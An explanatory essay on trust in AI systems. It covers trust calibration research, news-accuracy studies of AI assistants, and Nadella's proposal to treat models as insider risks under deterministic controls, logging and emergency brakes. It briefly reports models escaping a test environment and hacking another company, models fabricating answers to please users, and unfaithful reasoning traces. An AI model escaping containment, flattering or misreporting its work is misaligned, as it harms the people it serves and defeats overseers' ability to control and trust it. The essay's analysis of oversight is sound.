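# Trust in AI Systems: What Technology Leaders Say and Whether the Trust Is Warranted

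## What it means to trust an AI system

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when it could fail them. Researchers studied trust in autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls for decades before they turned to chatbots and AI agents. An AI agent doesn't only answer questions but also takes actions for someone, such as sending messages, running code or making payments. When the subject reached the public in 2026, some of the people warning against trusting AI were also selling it. On 10 October Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, wrote on X that companies were giving AI models sensitive data and the ability to take "mission-critical actions on our behalf", although nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or to particular values inside the model. He advised companies to treat powerful models as insider risks, according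 to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*. He also wrote that the most trustworthy system will be the one "that enables us to trust the model the least", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An ‘Insider Risk’*.

Nadella was not telling anyone to stop using AI, and Microsoft continues to sell it. His position is coherent, but only if we separate three things that people conflate in everyday speech. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, reliance is what the person does with the system's output or actions, and trustworthiness is how well the system does what people entrust to it.

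### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most current work takes these distinctions from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. Trust is needed only when there is both uncertainty and vulnerability, so people do not have to trust a calculator when they already know the sum, or a program whose failure would not harm them.

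Earlier writers disagreed about whether trust is a belief, an attitude, an intention or a kind of behaviour. Lee and See settle this with a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. For example, someone may believe that a program writes accurate summaries, come to trust it, plan to use it for tomorrow's report, and then rely on it by pasting in a summary without reading it.

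Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) mentions the opposite case, in which a person has little trust in a system but has to rely on it. An employee may be in this position after their firm withdraws the old software. Researchers therefore cannot reliably infer trust from usage figures, or behavior from survey answers about trust.

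*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, treats trust as a psychological state of the user and trustworthiness as a set of properties of the system, such as competence and reliability. A user's trust can therefore change without any change in the system's trustworthiness.

### Calibrated trust

This research never aimed to increase trust. Lee and See open with examples of both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Researchers now call the pilots' error overreliance (accepting output or actions one should have rejected) and the mill operators' error underreliance (rejecting what one should have accepted). Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse.

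Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. A calibrated user sits on the diagonal, an overtrusting user above it and a distrustful user below it. Whether a rise in average trust is good or bad therefore depends on where people started. A campaign that made everybody more trusting would help those below the line and harm those above it.

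Lee and See add two requirements beyond trust matching capability on average, which are resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. Someone who would give every AI product seven out of ten for trust has poor resolution, even though seven will sometimes be correct by luck. Trust has high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions and modes of a system rather than to the system as a whole. Somebody might reasonably trust an assistant to soften the tone of a letter but distrust its account of a tax rule. Trust should also have temporal specificity, which means that it changes when the system's capability changes. This is difficult with AI products because a supplier can change a model overnight without changing its name.

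Lawyers already face a version of this demand. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) studied the rules and guidelines on AI in the New York court system, including a 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion that bases the amount of checking on the tool and the specific task. Williams reads this as the same idea as functional specificity. To follow it, lawyers need to know how well a tool performs on each task, but Williams finds no adequate body of such evidence for legal AI. More generally, advice to calibrate trust is of little use to people who cannot find out what a system can do.

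### Which grounds for trust apply to software

The usual grounds for judging a system worthy of trust come from research on people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) wrote about colleagues and managers in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*. They define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Willingness is closer to action than Lee and See's attitude, although neither definition includes the act itself.

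Mayer and colleagues hold that three perceived qualities explain most of why one person finds another trustworthy:

- Ability is competence within some domain. A firm may trust an analyst with its figures and not with a first call to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any selfish profit motive.
- Integrity is adherence to a set of principles that the truster finds acceptable.

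Ability, honesty and attachment to the person who trusts you vary separately. For example, an able and honest manager with no attachment to an employee might use that employee's confession of a mistake in whatever way helps the company most.

Ability applies easily to software, because a program can have a good record on a task whether or not it has a mind. Lee and See call the equivalent quality in automation "performance", meaning what the automation does and how reliably it has done it.

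Integrity carries over in part. Its counterpart is process, which concerns how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Lee and See expect operators to trust automation whose algorithms they can understand. An engineer can inspect the rules of a conventional controller, but Nadella complains that today's models can't be understood in this way. A user can still observe whether a model behaves consistently, but this is limited evidence of integrity because, as Mayer and colleagues point out, a party may consistently serve itself.

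Benevolence is hard to apply to a machine. In Lee and See's words, "automation lacks intentionality", so it has no goodwill towards its user. They replace benevolence with purpose, meaning why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Because the machine embodies its designers' intentions, questions about goodwill become questions about the company behind it. A company selling subscriptions has a profit motive, which Mayer and colleagues exclude from benevolence. That motive does not make the company hostile to its customers, but they have trouble telling whether it is acting out of goodwill or for profit.

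In practice, trust may still begin with a system's purpose. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which operators who had read what the automation was for started with high trust in its purpose, before it had any track record. The buyer of a new AI product is in much the same position, with the maker's description but no experience of using it. Lee and See warn that trust with only one basis can be volatile.

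### Whether a machine can be the object of trust

Some people object to using the word "trust" for machines. They hold that one can rely on a machine, as one relies on a bridge, but can trust only something with a will of its own. The definition of trust in Mayer and colleagues has this limit, as it covers a party "who is perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". They were not discussing computers, but their reasons for the limit are relevant to computers. They argue that trust requires more than predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but this does not make employees more willing to be vulnerable to him.

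Lee and See quote Barber's (1983) distinction between expecting someone to perform a role competently and expecting them to honour a duty to put other people's interests above their own. The second expectation may be the missing element. A navigation system can be competent, but it cannot owe anyone a duty. If it fails, its owner has a faulty instrument, whereas a person whose adviser lies to her has been wronged. The distinction also matters in practice, because talk of a machine "betraying" its user can draw attention away from those who built, sold or chose it.

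Lee and See disagree and allow the trusted party to be "automation or another person". They argue from evidence that people respond socially to technology, that researchers can measure trust in automation consistently, and that operators tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. They concede that the relationship is lopsided, since the machine is unaware of what its user thinks of it and has no reason to earn the user's trust. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) that shows both how trust in machines resembles trust in people and how it differs. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump, some to an automatic controller and others to what they believed was a second operator but was in fact the same controller. Trust was more strongly related to the decision to hand over control when participants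 knew they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, the decision also depended on how trustworthy they believed they appeared to others.

The two positions are closer than they look. Mayer and colleagues require only that the truster *perceive* volition, and Lee and See observe that people attribute motives to automation as it takes on human traits such as speech. A user may therefore perceive volition in a fluent chatbot, which would satisfy the stricter definition whether or not the chatbot has a will. Lee and See's broad usage works for describing and predicting what people do, and the pasteurisation result would be hard to state without it. The narrow usage remains useful as a caution about relying on a machine's goodwill, since the only intentions that could support such confidence are those of its makers.

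Mayer and colleagues also explain that outside controls can make it safe to work with a party one does not trust, by reducing what one could lose. Nadella similarly asks companies to rely heavily on models but keep controls outside them, so that this reliance requires little trust in the models.

### Appropriate reliance as two rates

Courts and employers do not have to settle the dispute about machines and trust. As Williams points out, law regulates conduct, not attitudes, and the documents that impose duties on New York's lawyers do not invoke trust. Their requirements amount to appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

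Williams measures trust in a given tool for a given task by how often the user accepts correct output and how often the user catches incorrect output. Neither rate is useful alone, because a user can get a perfect score on the first by accepting everything and on the second by rejecting everything.

An invented example shows how the rates combine with the stakes. A system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Ana accepts them all. Ben accepts 72 of the right ones and rejects 15 of the wrong ones, so he acts on 5 errors. Cleo rejects them all. Acting on a right recommendation earns 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 1 or 10 points, depending on the stakes, and rejecting any recommendation scores zero.

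| User | Right output accepted | Wrong output caught | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80 − 20 = 60 | 80 − 200 = −120 |
| Ben | 72 of 80 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 72 − 5 = 67 | 72 − 50 = 22 |
| Cleo | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

Ana does nearly as well as Ben when errors do little harm, and she may well be the more sensible of the two if his checking takes an hour. But if an error loses ten times as many points as a success gains, she would have done better not to use the program at all. Her policy produces a net loss once each error loses more than 4 points, since 20 errors at 4 points each cancel her 80 successes. Ben's produces a net loss above 14.4 points per error (72 divided by 5), and beyond that point even a careful user with respectable rates should not use this system.

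The rates alone therefore cannot determine whether somebody should rely on a system. Williams borrows a fuller list of factors from risk analysis: how often a failure occurs, how severe it is, and how likely somebody is to catch it before it does harm. The example also makes Cleo look better than it should, because it assumes that rejecting a recommendation does no harm. That assumption would be false in a hospital that ignored a correct warning.

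### What is wrong with current measures

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* notes that much empirical work still asks users for one overall rating of their trust. That rating alone can't show whether trust is calibrated, because calibration depends on how trust compares with the system's capability. A disposition to trust automation also doesn't necessarily lead to careless use. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, reported by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low.

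Counting how often users follow the system's advice is hardly better. Ben follows it 77 times out of 100. Another user who accepted 77 recommendations at random would on average take about 62 right ones and 15 wrong ones, for a score of about 46 if each error subtracts 1 and about −92 if each subtracts 10. The two users agree with the system equally often but have little else in common. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that recorded only agreement, only accuracy or only changes of mind. Of 729 search results, 22 studies met all their criteria. Even these used three different conceptions of appropriate reliance and had no agreed set of metrics, which makes their results hard to compare. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so they offer little evidence about how experts rely on AI in their own field.

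Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) give a stricter definition, under which trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it (reported in Benk and Sokol, 2026, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*). Trust can match a system's quality and still fail this test. Suppose a man trusts his tax software because its interface is friendly, and the software happens to be excellent. He would trust it just as much if an update ruined it. In the usual experiment, researchers therefore vary how trustworthy a system is and see whether people's reliance changes with it.

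People's reliance on a system can also change when the system itself stays the same. Lee and See cite a study in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this effect. Reputation can still be useful under the causal definition, because a recommendation connects trust with quality if the person making it would not have recommended a bad product.

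Benk and Sokol go further, arguing that well-placed trust in correct advice does not show that a decision was good. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter and recommends it for that reason. She follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the advice was well placed, but the shortest path may have been the wrong thing to ask about. Calibration, they argue, assumes that somebody can say which outputs are correct, that the standard of correctness doesn't change, and that the goals and options are already known. These assumptions fail in what they call large-world problems, where goals and possible outcomes are partly unknown. The AI may even change the preferences its user would judge it by.

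Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs better mathematics, such as the framework of Guo and colleagues (2024), which grounds reliance in statistical decision theory. They answer that such a framework works only where somebody has already defined the problem. Their argument is conceptual, they report no new experiment, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined tasks. Their objection therefore matters a good deal when someone is choosing a career or a medical treatment, and very little when someone is checking whether a cited court case exists. The example of Ana, Ben and Cleo is a small world because it starts by stipulating that 80 recommendations are right.

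### Trusting an answer and delegating an action

Benk and Sokol use "delegating" for any decision to follow outside advice. For AI agents, it is more useful to define delegation narrowly, as giving a system the authority to act without approval of each step. A chatbot's answer has no effect until someone acts on it, so the reader has a chance to catch a mistake first, whereas an agent with delegated authority may have sent the message or made the payment before anyone looks.

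In Williams's terms, the same model may fail as often when it acts as when it recommends, but the chance of catching a failure before it does harm is much lower when it acts. If Ben's system acts on its recommendations at once, it takes all 80 right actions and all 20 wrong ones, and his score falls to Ana's however good his judgement is. Suppose he spots 15 of the errors afterwards and can undo half the harm of each. If an error takes 10 points off his score, he ends with 80 − 50 − 75 = −45, which is still worse than never having used the system. Late discovery helps more when the action can be reversed, as with writing a draft, than when it cannot, as with revealing a password to a stranger.

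Delegating a task to an AI system requires more trust than asking it for advice. A person who checks every answer needs very little trust. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust applies whether or not the person trusting can monitor the other party, but they observed that trust matters more as supervision decreases. In self-directed work teams, for example, trust has to replace supervision when direct observation becomes impractical.

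However, checking an AI system's output can miss what the system left out. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the system missed. A lawyer can look up the citation, but nothing on the page points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the work. The same problem arises with an agent that asks permission for every step, because nobody can approve or refuse a step that the agent never proposes.

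The power to intervene also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

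## The view that people may use AI but should check it

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, have both told the public that AI is useful but makes mistakes. They advise people to learn what it does well and verify the rest. This advice depends on people noticing wrong outputs and stepping in, which the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did not do.

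### What Altman and Pichai said

Altman made his best-known remark on the subject in June 2025, in the first episode of OpenAI's podcast. He told the host, Andrew Mayne, that people's high degree of trust in ChatGPT was "interesting" because AI hallucinates, meaning it makes up false statements and presents them as fact. "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he said, as quoted by NDTV. In the same episode he said he wanted to keep users' trust and worried that advertisements inside ChatGPT's answers could damage its credibility, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has started a new podcast*. These remarks are compatible because, in Lee and See's terms, Altman wanted people to trust the product's performance less but keep trusting its purpose.

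The warning was not new. Fortune (2023) reported that when a professor in New Delhi asked Altman in June 2023 about recipes with invented ingredients, he answered that hallucination would be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years. He had predicted only an improvement, but two years later he still thought the warning necessary. In July 2023 Google's UK head, Debbie Weinstein, advised users to check answers from Bard, then Google's chatbot, with a search engine. Fortune (2023) noted that Google acknowledged Bard's imperfections on its homepage but did not include her advice there.

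Pichai gave his version of this view to the BBC in November 2025, when an interviewer asked whether Gemini, Bard's successor, was always accurate. He replied that such models work by "predicting what's next" and are prone to errors, that Google lets Gemini use its search engine to make answers more accurate, and that the same tools help with creative writing. People therefore had to learn to use them "for what they're good at", he said, and "not blindly trust everything they say". Asked whether the investment in AI would leave the world with less reliable information, Pichai conceded that it would if people relied on AI systems alone, and said that journalism, teachers and doctors still mattered.

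Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Says Information Ecosystem Is Richer Than AI* complained that headlines and social media posts had reduced Pichai's remarks to "Don't blindly trust what AI tells you", as if he had told people not to trust AI. The complaint is only partly fair, because Pichai did use the words "blindly trust", and "blindly" leaves room for other kinds of trust. But the short version omits the advice to match the tool to the task. BBC's *Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai* included that advice in the article, though not in its headline.

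### The case for using AI and checking it

Every source of information is sometimes wrong, including newspapers, doctors and encyclopaedias. People use them anyway because they have some idea of when to look further.

Checking is also often much faster than doing the work. Suppose a job takes *w* minutes by hand, checking the AI's version takes *c* minutes, and the AI gets a share *p* of such jobs wrong. Someone who checks every result and redoes the wrong ones by hand spends *c* + *pw* minutes on average, so the AI saves time whenever *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*w*. If the job takes an hour, the check takes ten minutes and one result in five is wrong, the average is 10 + 12 = 22 minutes. If 45% of results were wrong, it would still be only 37 minutes. A high error rate therefore does not by itself refute Altman and Pichai. Their advice depends more on how long checking takes and on whether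 it catches the errors, as the formula assumes it does.

Warnings may also help people learn where AI makes errors, but some are more informative than others. Shibu reported in *Google CEO Warns Against ‘Blindly Trusting’ Whatever AI Says* that Google's AI summaries of search results carry the notice "AI responses may include mistakes". Because the notice is the same on every answer, it can lower readers' trust in all of them but can't help readers tell which to trust less. Pichai's distinction between creative writing and factual questions is more useful, although it still treats all factual questions alike.

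### How often news answers go wrong

The largest test of this kind on news shows how much factual questions differ. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and described it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an assistant built around web search. The questions came from real audiences, and with each one the broadcasters told the assistant to use their own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context, and "editorialization", meaning added words that imply a view the source did not express.

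They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. The 45% includes problems other than false statements. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant accuracy problems. Gemini did worst overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, because of its sourcing. On accuracy, the four assistants were within a few percentage points of one another.

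In January 2026 Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish press research company, presented a smaller repeat of the study, which asked each of three assistants 60 questions. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reported nearly the same totals.

| Answers with a significant problem | 18 countries, May–June 2025 | Poland, presented January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
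| Of any kind | 45% | 46% |
| In sourcing | 31% | 27% |
| In accuracy | 20% | 19% |
| Of any kind, Gemini | 76% | 57% |
| Of any kind, ChatGPT | 36% | 55% |
| Of any kind, Perplexity | 30% | 25% |
| Of any kind, Copilot | 37% | not tested |

The overall results were more similar than the results for individual assistants. ChatGPT did much worse in Poland and Gemini did better, but with 60 answers per assistant, chance alone could move a figure by about 13 percentage points either way. The Polish team also used different questions. The repeat study supports the finding that serious problems are common, but it is a poor guide to which assistant to choose.

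The first test has several limits. The graders worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for audiences. Few ordinary users tell an assistant whose material to use, so the sourcing figure may not apply to their questions. The test did not grade human-written answers on the same scale, so it cannot show that AI is a worse source than its rivals. The assistants also dated from spring 2025, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the BBC's figures suggest that assistants were improving. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 in the BBC's December 2024 round to 37% of 237 six months later, even though the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free ones in the second. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, but the 45% figure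 was still the one being cited in July 2026, as in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Someone deciding what to check will learn more from the differences between questions than from the total. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 47% of answers on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants had most difficulty with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and disputed claims. Pichai wants users to learn this sort of thing, but there are exceptions that few people would guess. At the end of May 2025, after Pope Francis had died and Leo XIV had been elected, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each said that Francis was the Pope, and Copilot's answer included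 the date of his death.

### Why models state falsehoods fluently

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns in the text it was trained on. A false sentence can be as likely a continuation as a true one, and the model writes both in the same style. Chatbot users therefore lack a cue they use with people, who often hesitate or qualify what they say when unsure.

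Training can make this worse. EBU and BBC quote OpenAI researchers Kalai and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that training and evaluation "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". On a test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and zero if it doesn't. Developers who select for high scores will therefore select models that guess. The researchers proposed evaluations that stop penalising uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost a point, for example, the same guess would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

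There may also be a commercial reason. Renata Krzewska, who heads the Polish research company, argues that users would go elsewhere if a model answered "I don't know" too often. Assistants have become less likely to decline questions, refusing 3% in the BBC's first round and 0.5% in the international test.

Web search, which Pichai offered as part of the remedy, gives a model newer and better material but doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. In the BBC's testing, Copilot used an outdated article from 2006 to describe a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way. Gemini misreported a White House page it cited, describing American tariffs on Canada and Mexico as covering "fentanyl-related items" when the page presented them as punishment for the two countries' failure to act against fentanyl trafficking.

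### Neff's objection and Google's answer

Gina Neff, professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, thinks this advice puts the burden on the wrong people. After Pichai's interview, she told BBC radio that AI systems "make up answers to please us", GDN Online reported. BOOM's *Sundar Pichai Warns* reports that she considered this dangerous on sensitive subjects such as health and news, and urged Google to take more responsibility for accuracy instead of passing the problem to users.

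Her approach is more efficient because an improvement to a model reaches every user at once, while a million people who check the same answer repeat the same work. The company also has test results that its users lack.

Google's answer has to be pieced together from Pichai's interview, in which he said that the company is proud of its work on accuracy, that the best current technology still makes some errors, and that Google was moving fast because consumers demanded it. The company also displays disclaimers. This is a reasonable reply to a demand for error-free AI, which nobody yet knows how to build, but a weaker reply to Neff, because a company that can't remove the errors can still choose where to put the product and what to tell people about it. EBU and BBC ask developers to publish their error rates regularly by language and market, which would make checking easier for everyone. The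 cross-check Pichai suggested has also become less independent, since Google now places AI answers in its search results. Markowska cites expert estimates that about a fifth of results may already include one.

Companies can also improve accuracy by narrowing the product. ChatEurope (2026), a European media project, runs a chatbot that answers only from its partners' news articles and links to its sources. After 16 months and nearly 89,700 messages, the team reported that this works as long as the articles contain the answer. But many users wanted advice on their own situation, which news articles can't supply. The team also replaced its fastest model, which had left out details from the articles, with a slower one. This is the project's own account and no substitute for an outside test, but it shows that a general assistant would have to give up some of its speed and range, which are its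 appeal, to meet Neff's demand.

### Where checking fails

Checking requires knowledge that the person asking often lacks. In the Polish test, 33% of answers on subjects from national newspapers had a significant problem, compared with 60% of answers on subjects from specialist magazines, such as health, building and gardening. Each figure comes from only a few dozen answers, but they suggest that errors may be most frequent where ordinary readers are least able to spot them. A confident answer can also persuade people that something they correctly believe is wrong. When a Portuguese broadcaster asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that the confusion came from science fiction films. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. In the BBC interview, Pichai looked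 forward to AI that helps people decide whether to buy a stock or how to weigh up a doctor's proposed treatment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Google’s Sundar Pichai says the job of CEO*). Few patients could verify its advice on treatment without asking another doctor.

In other cases, checking takes as much work as doing the job. Once *c* reaches *w* in the formula above, the AI saves nothing at any error rate. This can happen when checking for omissions, such as the precedent missing from a lawyer's research. Bad sourcing makes simpler checks harder too. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed a claim to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The claim came from a satirical programme, so anyone checking it had to start the search again. Only 4% of people say they always or often click through from a chatbot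 to the original source, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

Checking is also too late once an AI agent has acted. Pichai told the BBC that AI would be able to act for users within 12 months. In January 2026 Altman told an audience of developers that he had resolved not to give Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to his computer. He gave in after two hours because "the agent seems to really do reasonable things", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*. He expected that other users were doing the same, and he feared that people would slide into hoping for the best because failures were so rare, even though they could be catastrophic.

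Two good hours are weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose an agent does serious harm once in 10,000 actions. A user who watches 200 actions has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but across a million actions by many users, the agent would do serious harm about 100 times. Each user's experience would support giving the agent more access, and nearly all of them would be content with that decision until a rare failure occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). Altman had told the developers in January that problems with capable models might go unnoticed for weeks or months. He also said that the security infrastructure for using them safely did not yet exist, and suggested that someone found a start-up to build it.

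## The view that controls should be trusted and models should not

In his essay of 10 October 2026, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", Satya Nadella described the security infrastructure he thought capable models should have, nine months after Altman told developers that it did not yet exist. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Nadella addressed the essay to companies that let AI agents work with their data and systems. While Altman and Pichai ask users to check what a model produces, Nadella asks companies to set up their systems so that a model can do only limited harm even when nobody has caught its mistake. The essay is a personal view and announces no product, company policy or proposal for regulation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake*.

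### Keeping authority apart from intelligence

Suppose a kitchen equipment wholesaler uses an AI agent to match suppliers' invoices with its orders and pay them, and the agent pays £9,000 into the wrong account. If an ordinary accounting program had made this mistake, an engineer could have traced it to a piece of code and fixed the code. Nadella's argument starts from the fact that nobody can trace a model's mistake this way. The firm can tell the agent not to repeat the mistake, but it can't confirm that the cause is gone.

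According to Financial Express, Nadella also argues that nobody can outsource responsibility for what AI does on their behalf, so companies that let such agents act for them anyway remain responsible for the results, whatever the model's provider has promised. The wholesaler's suppliers would probably agree, because their contracts are with the wholesaler and they expect it to pay them, whoever made the model.

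Nadella concludes that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). The wholesaler can rent intelligence from an AI company, but it should decide which files the agent may read and which payments the agent may make. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* gives the example of a model that may recommend a transaction but not approve or execute it. Nadella wants companies to keep the model separate from the "harness" (the software that organises its work) and from the actions available to it.

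The argument for trusting controls over models requires that controls be easier to understand than models, as well as that models be hard to trace. Nobody can trace a bookkeeper's mistake to a particular brain cell, yet firms let bookkeepers pay bills. Nadella addresses this requirement by asking companies to surround models with "strong, deterministic system design", as quoted by Hindustan Times. A deterministic program gives the same result whenever it gets the same input. The wholesaler can test a £5,000 payment limit by trying to pay £5,001, and the limit will work the same way tomorrow, but an agent that refuses a suspicious invoice today may pay a slightly different one next week.

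### The seven principles in an accounts office

Nadella sets out seven principles for building such a system. One is model diversity, which means that no important outcome should depend on a single model and no model should be the only check on its own work. At the wholesaler, a second model from another maker could examine every invoice that gives new bank details. If each model misses one forged invoice in 20, both will miss only one in 400 if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in 20 if they miss the same forgeries. NDTV Profit (2026) notes in its account of the principles that using different models reduces dependence on one system's blind spots but can't eliminate all risks.

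Using different models also protects a firm if it loses access to one. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to cut off global access to its two flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*. A wholesaler that depended on either model to pay its bills would have had to pay them by hand.

However, using more models doesn't always bring more understanding. Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags ‘black box’ AI risks* gives an example in which a company could have one model do a task, another check it and a third monitor the process, and still be unable to inspect any of them. Nadella calls such arrangements "nested black boxes". At least one check should therefore be something other than a model.

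The wholesaler could add independent controls by having its bank refuse any payment that exceeds £5,000 or goes to an account missing from a list that only the finance manager can edit. The agent can't raise the limit, even if a forged invoice leads it to treat the case as urgent. Clubic's *Pour le patron de Microsoft, l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite* connects this idea with a basic security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanisms governing its permissions.

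To contain a model, Nadella wants companies to assume from the start that it is compromised, for example because an attacker has gained control of it. The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella’s AI safety plan* (2026) identifies this assumption as the key difference between his proposals and others from the industry. He must mean it as a planning assumption, because no company would knowingly use a model that an attacker controlled. Companies that adopt it deliberately trust the model less than its record might justify. A wholesaler that uses an agent to pay invoices, for instance, could let it pay only from a separate account holding one day's money, and give a named employee the means to stop it partway through a batch, which Nadella calls an "emergency brake".

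Two of the principles concern evidence. Under "observe everything", each meaningful action should leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. If a supplier complains about a missing payment, the wholesaler needs the bank's record, because the agent's own report may be wrong. Under independent auditability, the firm's accountant likewise shouldn't have to judge the agent from a report the agent compiled.

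Nadella also calls it "non-negotiable" that companies can see a model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering. According to Clubic, he won't accept "neuralese", a model's internal language, as an excuse for opacity. But he thinks visible reasoning is not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful. For example, an agent might write that it compared an invoice with the order when it did not.

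Verifiability means continually testing the whole system, including how it fails. Paying a thousand genuine invoices correctly is little evidence of how the agent will handle a fraudulent one. The wholesaler might therefore test the agent with duplicate invoices, forged invoices and invoices containing hidden instructions to pay at once, and repeat the tests after every update.

The remaining principle is incident disclosure. If the agent leaks suppliers' bank details, the wholesaler should promptly tell those suppliers, and then share more widely what went wrong and which controls failed. Other firms may have the same weakness, and without disclosure they would each learn of it only through a loss of their own. Business Today adds that companies should disclose the details of their set-up that affect how agents behave while running.

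### Models as employees

The word "insider" in Nadella's title is a security term for someone with legitimate access to an organisation. He says companies already manage powerful insiders by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges, logging their activity and setting boundaries. He had used parts of this comparison before. Windows Central's *Satya Nadella* page lists an earlier article about his wanting companies to treat AI agents like staff. Jacobs reports in *Satya Nadella starts blogging about AI* that, in his first blog post, from December 2025, he predicted systems that "account for memory and entitlements". Entitlements are what a user or program may see and do. At the wholesaler, the agent would have its own login instead of borrowing the finance manager's. The firm could then tell their payments apart and withdraw the agent's access without locking her out.

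Nadella makes the comparison because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, even without bad intentions. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), from an organisation that studies AI safety, makes the same comparison for US government agencies. It quotes a definition of insider risk that covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". This breadth is useful because the wholesaler needs the same payment limit whether its agent misread an invoice, believed a forged one or was working against the firm.

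Some of the limits of the comparison already apply to people. For example, limiting privileges gives less protection against someone whose job requires dangerous access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* includes the case of Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba and had access to the identities of covert agents.

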